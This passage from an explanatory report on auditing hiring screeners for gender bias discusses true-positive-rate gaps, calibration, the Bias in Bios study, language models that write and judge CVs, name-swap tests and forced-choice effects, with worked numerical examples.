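A calibrated score can still be very unfair. Liu and colleagues mention the extreme case of scoring everyone at their group's average. In the invented pool, every woman would score 0.25 and every man 0.33, so a cutoff of 0.30 would pass all the men and none of the women. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a more realistic case, in which a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and scores people only by postal district. If Black and white residents of each district default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still reject creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk districts by ignoring their incomes and credit histories.

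Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore insist on using all the relevant information available. They also think designers often have little room to change the distribution of risk, because the data are fixed. An employer has more room, because it decides whether to ask for a work sample and whether its screener reads descriptions of past work or only job titles. If job titles reveal less about women's abilities than about men's, many qualified women can score too low to pass even when the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone. The TPR gap would reveal this problem, which a comparison at the margin would miss.

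### A zero gap that hides unequal treatment

The objection also works in reverse. Suppose that in another pool, women tend to apply only when they are confident of their qualifications, so three quarters of the qualified women are strong, compared with half of the qualified men.

| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | 60 / 75 = 80% | 90 / 100 = 90% | −10 points |
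| **Adequate** | 10 / 25 = 40% | 50 / 100 = 50% | −10 points |
| **All qualified** | 70 / 100 = 70% | 140 / 200 = 70% | 0 |

This screener satisfies equal opportunity, although a woman at either level is less likely to pass than a man at the same level. If it treated women and men at the same level equally, the women's TPR would be 80%.

Under the theorem's assumptions, if two groups have the same spread of ability but different averages, and the test makes mistakes, equal treatment at every level of ability produces a gap. A gap of zero can therefore be evidence that the screener treats equally able people differently.

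### Comparing within bands

One reply to the objection is to sort qualified applicants into bands by how well qualified they are, then compare women with men within each band. Psychologists have long done something similar with test questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* if it is harder for women than for men of equal ability (*FairTree*, 2026). *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Suk and Han, 2024) adapts this approach to algorithms, and a follow-up paper extends it to combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* similarly counts a model as biased when it gives different scores to groups with the same true level of a trait.

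Bands can separate two explanations of the same gap. The table shows two ways the invented pool's TPRs of 60% and 75% could have arisen.

| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Different mix:** strong | 36 / 40 = 90% | 126 / 140 = 90% | 0 |
| **Different mix:** adequate | 24 / 60 = 40% | 24 / 60 = 40% | 0 |
| **Different treatment:** strong | 35 / 50 = 70% | 90 / 100 = 90% | −20 points |
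| **Different treatment:** adequate | 25 / 50 = 50% | 60 / 100 = 60% | −10 points |

To measure how much of a gap comes from treatment, the tester can apply the men's pass rate in each band to the women in that band. In the first version, 60 women would pass, the same as the actual number, so the whole gap comes from the mix. In the second, 75 would pass, so the whole gap comes from treatment. In real pools, both will often contribute to the gap.

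Wide bands remove only part of the effect of the mix, because women and men may still be spread differently within a band. In the normal-curve example, splitting qualified people at one standard deviation above the bar reduces the gap from about −4 points to about −1 in each band. Narrower bands would reduce it further but contain fewer people.

A more serious problem is that the tester now needs to know how well qualified each person is. Most labels record only whether someone is qualified, and raters who undervalue women can distort a finer label too. Suppose raters mistakenly place a random half of the strong women from the "different mix" version in the adequate band. Of the 80 women then in that band, 42 (53%) would pass, compared with 40% of the men. A screener that treats equals equally would appear to favour women, and the tester would miss a real disadvantage of similar size for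 women.

The bands, like the definition of "qualified", have to reflect the job's requirements. Otherwise, an employer could use them to explain away a gap that its own preference created.

### Whether the cause matters

Another reply is that the gap matters even when equal treatment produces it. In the opening example, the screener wrongly rejects 40 of every 100 qualified women and 30 of every 100 qualified men. The rejected women lose interviews they deserved because the screener is bad at recognising qualified candidates. Cole's principle that the institution should bear the consequences of a weak test applies whether or not the test treats equals equally.

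Borsboom and colleagues see a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups. When a test decides who wins a place, they lean towards fairness to individuals, quoting the statistician Howard Wainer: "Contests must be as fair as possible." On this view, it is wrong to use group membership to improve a prediction about someone. But they also warn that if more of the people selected from one group turn out to be unsuitable, others may treat that as grounds for prejudice against the whole group.

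The better reply depends on the accusation. The overall gap is weak evidence that a screener treats a woman worse than an equally able man, and to test that claim the tester needs the results for each band. The gap does directly measure whether the screener rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. This second claim is easier to establish, but it doesn't show that the screener discriminates, and it calls for a different remedy.

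That remedy is to make fewer mistakes about people near the bar. Borsboom and colleagues suggest giving extra questions to anyone whose score is close to the cutoff, regardless of group. They call this the "dog bone method", after the shape of a plot of scores against ability, which narrows in the middle. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) gives some general support for improving accuracy. It measures how far a classifier departs from the ideal of a single threshold and proves that, for well-behaved data, more accurate classifiers depart less, within a margin.

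An employer could ask everyone near the cutoff for a short work sample, or have a recruiter read their CVs again. If this raised the pass rate for adequate candidates in the opening example from 50% to 80%, the TPRs would be 82.5% for women and 85% for men. The gap would shrink from −10 points to −2.5 without separate cutoffs, but the employer would need places for the extra people who passed. A second reading would not help a qualified woman whose first score was far below the cutoff, for instance because a keyword filter did not recognise her job title.

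## Gaps that remain when names and pronouns are removed

An employer that suspects its screener treats women and men differently can try to hide gender from it by deleting names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from each CV. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this in *Bias in Bios*, the study that made the TPR gap between women and men a standard measure in research on language and hiring. They found that deletion reduces the gap but does not close it.

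### Predicting occupations from biographies

The researchers needed many texts about people whose gender and occupation they could establish, so they collected short biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that opened with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 biographies with a median length of 72 words. Professors had the most biographies (118,400) and rappers the fewest (1,406). The researchers took each person's occupation from the opening sentence and their gender from the pronouns.

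They then cut off the opening sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They used three ways of turning text into numbers:

- a *bag of words*, which records which words appear and ignores their order;
- *word embeddings*, which give each word a list of numbers, similar for words used in similar contexts, and average these lists over the biography;
- a *recurrent neural network*, which reads the words in sequence and learns how much weight, or attention, to give each.

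Each classifier was trained once on the full text and once with the person's first name and eleven gender words, such as "she", "his" and "mr", deleted. The classifiers were then tested on 99,335 biographies not used in training. Women's true-positive rate (TPR) for surgery, for example, is the share of female surgeons whom the classifier identifies as surgeons.

For each classifier, the researchers calculated the TPR gap in every occupation and correlated it with women's share of that occupation.

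| Text representation | Correlation, gender words kept | Correlation, gender words deleted | Predictions that change when gender words are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bag of words** | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| **Word embeddings** | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| **Recurrent network** | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

A positive correlation means that the classifiers tend to miss women in occupations with few women, and men in occupations with few men. Deleting the gender words made the gaps smaller and left overall accuracy roughly the same, but the pattern persisted.

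When names and pronouns were removed, the correlation between the gap in each occupation and women's share of that occupation fell from about 0.85 to about 0.73. The correlation would be the same if every gap were halved, so it doesn't measure how much the gaps shrank. De-Arteaga and colleagues do report that some occupations still had very large gaps.

The last column comes from a separate check on the classifiers trained on full text. The researchers removed first names, swapped the other gender words for their opposites, and counted how many predictions changed. Some of the changes seem to reflect stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier classified some female rappers correctly only after the swap, and it had previously labelled 14.7% of them as models. It had also labelled as attorneys 7.1% of the male paralegals it classified correctly only after the swap.

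Training a classifier only for accuracy can reward this behaviour. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have biographies that describe hospital work in identical terms. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. If the classifier is given gender, it is most accurate when it labels every man a surgeon and every woman a nurse. It then classifies 130 of the 200 people correctly, including all the male surgeons but none of the female ones. Without gender, it is most accurate when it labels everybody a nurse. The TPR gap disappears because the classifier now misses all the surgeons, and it classifies only 110 people correctly. Accuracy barely changed in the real data, presumably because most biographies contain enough other clues to the occupation.

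### How a lower TPR compounds an imbalance

When the under-represented gender in an occupation also has the lower TPR, its share of the people correctly identified falls below its share of the occupation. The proof takes one application of Bayes' rule. Let *s* be women's share of the occupation, and let *T*w and *T*m be the TPRs of women and men. Then:

P(woman | correctly identified) = *s* × *T*w ÷ [*s* × *T*w + (1 − *s*) × *T*m]

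The expression in square brackets is the TPR for the whole occupation, an average of the women's and men's rates weighted by their numbers. If *T*w is lower than *T*m, then *T*w is also lower than this average. So *s* is multiplied by a fraction below 1, and the result is smaller than *s*.

Surgeons are the paper's main example. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. With gender words kept, the bag-of-words classifier identifies 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, a gap of −16.5 points. Of every 1,000 surgeons, it identifies about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women are 11.6% of the surgeons it finds.

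Women's share falls further if the process repeats. Each round multiplies the number of women per man by the ratio of women's TPR to men's, here 0.77. If the surgeons found in one round were the whole pool for the next and the ratio stayed the same, women's share would fall to 9.2% after the second round and 7.2% after the third. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten rounds of this kind using the recurrent network's gaps. In their simulation, the gap widens as a group's share shrinks, which reduces that share further. This repeated filtering is a poor forecast for a whole profession, which also takes in newly trained people every year. It is closer to what happens when a developer trains each new screener on the people the last one passed.

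De-Arteaga and colleagues connect the result to an idea from political philosophy, that people have a duty not to let an earlier injustice inform actions that make it worse. If few surgeons are women because of past discrimination, a classifier that recognises female surgeons less often than male ones compounds that injustice. For a similar reason, the National Research Council committee objected to test errors that fall on groups already at a disadvantage. Both arguments depend on why the imbalance exists, which the biographies can't show.

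The theorem covers only qualified applicants who pass. Women's share of everyone who passes can move in the opposite direction. In the invented pool, women are 33% of qualified applicants and 29% of the qualified applicants who pass, but 36% of everyone who passes, because the screener lets through a larger share of unqualified women than of unqualified men. An employer that checked only the make-up of its interview list would miss the compounded imbalance among qualified applicants.

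### What deletion leaves behind

If removing gender words left the same mix of biographies for women and men within an occupation, any classifier would identify both groups at the same rate. A remaining gap larger than chance would produce is therefore evidence that the biographies still differ.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested this directly by training classifiers to predict a person's gender from the edited text. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so the classifiers could not infer gender from occupation. Random guessing would be right half the time, while the bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%.

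The words that most helped the network were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An employer could delete those too, but so many words correlate somewhat with gender that deleting all of them would not be feasible.

The occupation classifier may have used such words as substitutes. After training on the edited text, the network gave the word "women" more weight in every occupation than it did when trained on text that included pronouns. This evidence is suggestive at best. Attention weights show which words a network emphasises, but not what it would have predicted without them. "Women" can also be a legitimate clue to an occupation, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health. The network also gave the word some weight in occupations with little or no TPR gap, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

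The researchers also gave full biographies to the network trained on biographies without gender words. It put a great deal of weight on "she", even though the word was absent from its training data. The word embeddings already linked "she" to words that were in that data. An employer that deletes gender words from its training data but not from the CVs it later screens may therefore gain very little.

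De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the remaining text differs, but their study doesn't separate them. Women and men may describe the same work differently, or they may specialise in different parts of an occupation. The remedy depends on the cause. If a larger share of female than male surgeons work in a specialty whose biographies read like those of physicians, the classifier could treat every surgeon in that specialty alike and still miss more women, which is the effect of a different mix described earlier. If instead women in the same specialty are missed because they write less about their achievements, the employer could look for evidence that depends less on self-promotion, such as a work sample.

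### Biographies are not CVs

Predicting someone's occupation is a different task from judging whether they could do a particular job. The classifiers in *Bias in Bios* assign each person one of 28 occupations and don't distinguish an excellent surgeon from a barely competent one. Nobody in the data applied for a job, and the classifiers can label any number of people as surgeons.

CVs also differ from the biographies in the study. A CV normally states the applicant's job titles, but the researchers removed the sentence that gave each person's occupation. The biographies are in the third person, some were probably written by someone other than their subject, and people with biographies online are not typical of the workforce. A recruiter who uses software to search web pages for surgeons could see similar errors, but an employer screening applications for a surgical post has no reason to expect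 a gap of −16.5 points and has to measure its own.

Later researchers have nevertheless used the biographies to test ways of shrinking the gap. Romanov and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the first, changed the training instead of the text, penalising the classifier when its confidence in a person's true occupation was correlated with the embedding of that person's name. The method uses names only during training and needs no gender labels. It reduced both gender and race gaps while barely lowering the overall TPR.

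Deletion has worked better on synthetic applicants than it did in *Bias in Bios*. In the experiment described earlier, where screeners learned from scores with a penalty for women, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues removed nearly all of the gap by masking names and gendered words. Masking was somewhat less accurate than their other method, which left a small gap but found more of the qualified candidates. The result is encouraging, but the underlying scores in those data were balanced by gender. Real women and men may differ in experience, specialty and style, and any of these differences can bring a gap back.

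### CVs that language models write and judge

Applicants now use language models to write their CVs, and a model can word a CV differently depending on the applicant's gender. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, examines CVs that one model writes and a model then assesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers used six models to generate 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation, and assigned the applicant's gender at random. Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The team had registered its plan two years earlier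 in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), which proposed comparing CVs written for a woman, for a man and for someone of unstated gender.

Random assignment rules out prior differences in ability or specialty between the women and men, which *Bias in Bios* could not do. The invented people have no careers before a model writes their CVs, so any systematic difference between the women's and men's CVs comes from the models.

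After the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar clues, a classifier still identified with 81% accuracy whether a model had written a CV for a woman or a man. The CVs written for women placed more emphasis on friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which Antipov notes rarely lead to promotion. The 81% accuracy is well above the 65% to 68% for the web biographies, but the two results come from different texts and classifiers. Part of the difference may arise because a model told to write for a woman repeats the same few phrases, while real women's writing varies more.

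#### A near-zero average

The models' assessments varied with the share of women in each occupation. Female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male applicants in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Across all 98 occupations, the difference was close to zero.

In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, wants auditors to test each occupation separately, because a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. He also thinks opposite gaps in different occupations cancelling out explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. That is plausible for studies that covered different jobs, but it could not explain a model that favoured women across a wide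 range of jobs.

Each gender does worse in occupations where it is rare, the same pattern as in *Bias in Bios*, but here in newer models and on a task much closer to screening. The similarity doesn't prove a common cause. The older classifiers learned the link between gender and occupation from their training biographies, while the language models already had it before they were given the task.

A score difference of only 2.7% can change who gets through. In a simulation of hiring, women in the occupations with the fewest women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. If the typical score is 75, for example, 2.7% is about two points. Taking two points off every woman's score would not change the outcome for most of them. But if 5% of the women would otherwise have scored less than two points above the cutoff, they would all fail, and the women's pass rate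 would drop by five percentage points.

The 4.8-point gap in pass rates is a TPR gap only if every CV describes someone able to do the job it was written for. Otherwise, it is a difference in selection rates.

Bayes' rule shows how much such a gap could compound an imbalance. In an occupation where women are 8% of qualified applicants, their share of those who pass falls only to 7.3% if the employer passes 50% of the qualified men and 45.2% of the qualified women. It falls to 4.3% if a more selective employer passes 10% of the men and 5.2% of the women. The gap is 4.8 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio of women's TPR to men's is 0.90 in the first and 0.52 in the second.

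#### What the employer can change

The researchers separated two causes of the difference in scores. Models sometimes gave the same CV a different score when only the stated gender changed, and the wording they had chosen for women and men also affected the result. Hiding gender from the screener addresses only the first cause. The 4.8 points reflect both, so they can't be read as the gap that would remain after names and pronouns are removed.

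Telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20% whatever the occupation, according to SMC España. Carrasco Farré finds this worrying because, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions. The results also depended on how a model learned the applicant's gender. When a name indicated it, five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

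When the researchers supplied specific education and experience, the CVs written for women and men became more alike, but the bias in assessing them persisted. An employer could apply this by asking every applicant for the same specific facts on a form, which leaves a writing tool less room to add stereotypes. This is worth testing because all the results come from invented applicants, in English, with the US labour market as the reference. The employer would also have to record each applicant's gender where the screener can't see it, in order to calculate the two TPRs and find out whether hiding gender had worked.

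## Name-swap tests and what they leave out

A name-swap test gives a screener the same CV under a woman's name and under a man's name, then compares the decisions. Economists have long tested employers similarly by sending them fictitious applications. Only the name changes, so a consistent difference in the decisions must be a response to the name. The tester can establish this without determining who is qualified, which is the hardest part of measuring a TPR gap.

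A name-swap test measures only how perceived gender affects the decision about a particular CV, whereas the TPR gap compares real groups of qualified women and men, whose CVs may differ in many other ways.

### What a name swap detects

Suppose a tester took the CVs of all the qualified women in a pool, put men's names on them, and ran them through the screener again. The new pass rate splits the TPR gap into two parts:

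- effect of the name = pass rate of the women's CVs under women's names − pass rate of the same CVs under men's names
- effect of the CVs = pass rate of the women's CVs under men's names − pass rate of the men's CVs under men's names

The two parts add up to the TPR gap, and a name-swap test measures only the first.

The earlier example of career breaks in the invented pool shows how much a name-swap test can miss. Suppose the screener ignores names, so men with a break pass at the same rate as women with a break, and men without a break pass at the same rate as women without one.

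| | Qualified women passed | Qualified men passed |
|---|---|---|
| **No career break** | 45 / 50 = 90% | 135 / 150 = 90% |
| **Career break** | 15 / 50 = 30% | 15 / 50 = 30% |
| **All** | 60 / 100 = 60% | 150 / 200 = 75% |

With men's names, 60 of the 100 women's CVs would still pass, so a name-swap test would find no difference. The whole −15-point gap arises because half of the qualified women have had a career break, compared with a quarter of the qualified men. Differences in wording or type of experience could produce the same result.

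If every CV in a name-swap test describes a qualified person, as Castleman and colleagues' base CVs do, the difference in pass rates is a TPR gap, but only for an artificial pool in which women and men have identical CVs. For example, if 70 of 100 qualified CVs pass under women's names and 74 pass under men's, the gap in that pool is −4 percentage points. This gap leaves out any effect of differences between real women's and men's CVs.

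### Choosing between two equal candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and asked them to pick the better qualified candidate. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The test used ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, all written by language models.

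The models chose the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 valid answers. All 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Women were also chosen more often than men in all 70 professions, although the margin for carpenters could have been due to chance. The preference tended to be stronger in professions with a larger share of women, but unlike in the 2026 PNAS study, it did not reverse in professions with few women.

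A model that ignores names picks the same CV both times, so it picks the woman once and the man once. The 56.9% therefore means that the share of pairs in which the woman's name won both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man's name did.

Other details that should not matter also affected the choice. The models picked whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender had. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a name raised that candidate's chance of being picked to 53%, and adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the share of picks that were women to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman, the preference for women disappeared.

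In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal, but no CVs. They asked six small open models whether to interview "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates, then asked again with the options reversed.

| Model | Ms. X chosen, original order | Ms. X chosen, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministral 8B** | 1.4% | 99.9% |
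| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| **Granite 3.1 8B** | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 87.3% | 99.2% |

The paper's abstract describes most of the models as favouring men, but three of the six chose women more often in the original order, and four did in the reversed order. Ministral's answers depended almost entirely on the order, so its average of about 51% for Ms. X across both orders shows only that gender had little effect on its choices.

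An even split overall can also hide sorting by occupation. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it recommended women for half of the advertisements. Even then, between 21% and 38% of the women would have had to change occupations to match the men's distribution. Most of the models also tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs.

### Separate decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* comes closer to ordinary screening because its models judge each candidate separately. Its gender test covers 13 models and 48,048 pairs of profiles per model. The profiles in each pair have the same education and work history but different names. The profiles go with about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs.

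GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured men. Out of 48,048 pairs, it passed only the man in 1,750 and only the woman in 827, a gap of −1.9 percentage points. The name changed the decision in 5.4% of pairs, so the gap understates how often names mattered. Some of those changes may have been due to the particular names rather than gender.

Ten of the 12 newer models significantly favoured women. Their gaps ranged from +0.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to +5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku, with the next largest at +2.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.1. Gemma's gap would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear preference. These figures are differences in selection rates, not TPR gaps.

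### Why forced choices exaggerate

A model that must choose between two equally qualified candidates can't decide on merit, so even a slight preference can determine its choice. When the model judges each CV separately, the same preference changes the outcome only for CVs close to the cutoff.

Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100, its scores vary at random with a standard deviation of two points, and a woman's name adds half a point. If a woman and a man are equally good candidates, the woman will score higher about 57% of the time and the man about 43%, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the model instead passes or rejects each CV separately, and about 2% of CVs fall in each one-point range near the cutoff, the extra half point raises women's pass rate by only about one percentage point.

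Rozado's results fit this explanation. When the models rated CVs one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, according to the study's preprint (Rozado, 2025). No individual model showed a significant difference.

Research on models that judge other kinds of text has produced similar results. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that comparing answers in pairs strengthened models' preference for long or authoritative-sounding ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added irrelevant features that a judging model was known to favour. This reversed about 35% of its choices when it compared answers in pairs, but only 9% of its judgements when it scored each answer alone. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models gave competing answers average scores that did not differ significantly, yet still picked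 winners when asked to compare them. On many questions, they picked a different winner when they repeated the comparison.

The clearest evidence from CVs concerns ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) used 620 CVs that differed only in a closing section on interests and community activities, hinting at the candidate's background. When nine open models had to choose between CVs, one comparison gave an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so in at least 94% of comparisons, and the disparity disappeared.

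Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. It is a poor measure of how a model would treat applicants one at a time, but an employer that makes a model choose between finalists, with no ties allowed, would subject them to that disparity. The test should therefore use the same decision format as the employer.

Judging each CV separately can also hide bias. Most of Chen and Xiao's models shortlisted every candidate, so those models showed no difference in pass rates. A name-swap test that uses only excellent CVs can miss a bias that affects people who barely meet the standard. The tester should include qualified CVs close to the cutoff, where a small penalty changes decisions.

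The same exaggeration can occur inside a single yes-or-no decision. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested decision models, which give each permitted answer a probability instead of writing text. An application then usually acts on the most probable answer. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 59% when asked whether a girl or a boy had written a phrase that held no clue. But in the cases where its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it was "girl" 89% of the time.

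Outcomes changed much less when most of the models' decisions had a clear answer. In 3,150 pairs of yes-or-no questions about matters such as loans and visas, replacing a man with a woman changed the top answer in 34 to 110 pairs, depending on the model. An auditor who looks only at average probabilities or scores may therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect on people.

### Tests that come closer to the TPR gap

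#### Including unqualified candidates

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, propose an audit method that calculates a TPR directly. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model writes base CVs without signs of identity, some that match a job and some that do not. It then adds details such as a name, an age or a disability while keeping the qualifications fixed.

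Testers can also use the unqualified CVs to check the false positive rate. A screener that gave extra points to everyone with a certain identity might still pass all the qualified candidates, in which case a test with only qualified candidates would miss the favouritism.

The worked example covers five jobs and 100 base candidates, each with a neutral version and nine variants. A program ranks the candidates for each job, and the top 15 count as passed. Each variant's TPR differs from the neutral version's by 0 to 4 percentage points, within the method's tolerance of 10. The published rates imply about 50 qualified candidates across the five jobs, so a 4-point gap is about two people.

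We can learn little about gender from these results because each variant changes several things at once, and no two versions differ only in gender. One variant describes an older woman who lives far away and speaks English and French, while the neutral version describes a young man who lives nearby and speaks only French. Yashwant and colleagues also report the gap without its sign, though they mention that five variants had a higher TPR than the neutral version.

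A bigger problem is that the method ranks each variant separately, so candidates compete only with others who have the same added identity. If the screener took ten points off every woman's score, the order among the women would not change, the same 15 would pass, and the TPR gap would be zero. Only the audit's separate comparison of average scores would reveal the penalty. The tester could fix this by ranking the women's and men's versions together or applying the same score cutoff to both.

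#### Counting who drops off the shortlist

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by changing one CV at a time. They used 572 real CVs without names, from 11 occupations, and had each model rank the CVs within an occupation. They then added a line such as "Gender: Female" to the top of one CV and rescored only that CV. Their main measure for shortlists is the share of candidates in the original top five whom the change pushes out.

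Models can also score the same CV differently from run to run. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore ran the original CVs seven times to see how much the top five changed without any edits.

| Model | Pushed out after "Gender: Male" | Pushed out after "Gender: Female" | Typical change with no edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **JEV** | 5.5% | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| **Laya** | 17.6% | 15.7% | 0% |
| **GPT-6.1 Sol** | 10.0% | 8.0% | 18.3% |
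| **GPT-6 Luna** | 37.0% | 37.0% | 29.6% |

Without the last column, GPT-6 Luna might look heavily biased, even though most of its changes would probably have happened anyway. Laya always gives the same answer to the same CV, but adding almost any line to a CV lowers that candidate's rank. Comparing the two gender columns removes most of that effect.

JEV, a decision model, dropped more candidates labelled as men from the top fives than candidates labelled as women. The difference was larger when a name indicated gender, with 8.2% dropped for men's names and 2.7% for women's. The top fives had only 55 places in total, so this difference amounts to about three people. Women's names scored an average of just 0.16 points out of 100 higher than men's.

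This measure resembles a false negative rate because it counts people who lose a place they would otherwise have had. But the model's own ranking determines who would have had a place, and the CVs have no labels showing whether those people are qualified. A qualified woman whom the model ranked 20th from the start would never be counted.

A second dataset in the study does have such labels. In its test data, 902 of the 1,759 pairs of CVs and job descriptions count as a fit. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 54% of these, so its TPR was 46%. The researchers did not run the gender test on these CVs because of the cost. Adding women's and men's names to the CVs in the 902 pairs would give a TPR for each gender, but the women and men compared would still have identical CVs.

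### Tracing a difference through the CV

Measuring the part of the gap that name swaps leave out requires CVs that differ between women and men in realistic ways. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic CVs from US population data for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Women and men in the dataset differ in education and years of experience roughly as they do in the workforce.

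Language models scored each CV from 0 to 100. Yu and colleagues then divided the difference between women's and men's average scores, adjusted for race and age, into three causal pathways:

- **Qualifications:** gender is linked to education and experience, which affect the score.
- **Name and address:** gender is linked to the name and possibly the home state, which affect the score.
- **Direct:** gender affects the score in some way that the other two pathways do not cover.

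For each of the first two pathways, they estimate how the average score would change if only the details in that pathway changed from what is typical of women to what is typical of men. The result can depend on which pathway's details change first, so they average the results from both orders.

The table gives the results for accountants, with the signs reversed so that a negative number means women score lower. It omits the fourth language model because its estimates were too uncertain to divide.

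| Model | Total difference | Qualifications | Name and address | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | −1.2 | −1.6 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | −1.1 | −2.0 | +6.2 | −5.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | −2.3 | −2.0 | +3.0 | −3.4 |

The estimates in the last two columns may be unreliable. These CVs do not state the applicant's gender, so a model has to infer it, mainly from the name. Separating the effect of gender from that of the name requires comparing women and men with the same kind of name, but very few men have names typical of women. Having so few comparable people often produces large estimates that nearly cancel out.

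The sum of the two columns is more trustworthy, and is roughly what a name swap would detect if home states matter little. It is +0.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, +1.0 for Gemini and −0.3 for Llama. A name-swap test of the first two models would therefore probably find a slight preference for women. Women still scored lower overall because their education and experience, as the models weighed them, more than cancelled this advantage.

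These figures cover all applicants, so they are not TPR gaps. Comparing only qualified people would remove the part of the qualifications pathway that arises because more of one gender fall short of the standard. Qualified women and men may still differ in their qualifications, such as years of experience, and in wording and career breaks. These differences contribute to the TPR gap, but a name swap detects none of them. PopResume also misses some of them, because its CVs come from templates that describe women's and men's work in the same style.

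Yu and colleagues say business necessity may justify the qualifications pathway, depending on the context. For example, a screener might reward ten years' experience in a job that takes two years to learn. If the extra years caused a gap between women and men who could all do that job, the gap would be hard to defend.

### Bias in either direction

The most common result in these experiments is a preference for women's names, which a tester who looks only for bias against women could overlook. Women's names did better with all of Rozado's models and with most of the newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which tested five models in a Japanese setting, also found higher scores for women's names. The difference was clear for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but not for Llama 3.3 70B. Five of Havinga's six decision models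 also favoured women, by at most 1.5 percentage points in the average probability of a favourable answer.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that developers' later training pushed models away from an earlier preference for men. This is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and does not test the cause. The direction of the preference also varies. Qwen and Llama 3.1 chose men more often in the Indian test, and the direction depended on the occupation in the PNAS study.

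A test should be two-sided, able to detect a preference for either gender, and should report which gender the screener favored. A one-sided test for harm to women would miss the gap in Claude 3 Haiku, which passed men 5.8 points less often than women. A man rejected because of his name has the same complaint as a woman would, and US law protects both.

The sign also matters because the effect of the name can offset the effect of the CVs. Suppose that 60 of the 100 qualified women's CVs in the invented pool pass under women's names, but only 55 would pass under men's names. A name-swap test on those CVs would show a five-point advantage for women, although qualified women pass 15 points less often than qualified men. If the employer hid names and the screener then treated all CVs as it now treats those with men's names, women's TPR would fall to 55% and the gap would widen from −15 to −20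 points.

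## How many qualified candidates a reliable estimate needs

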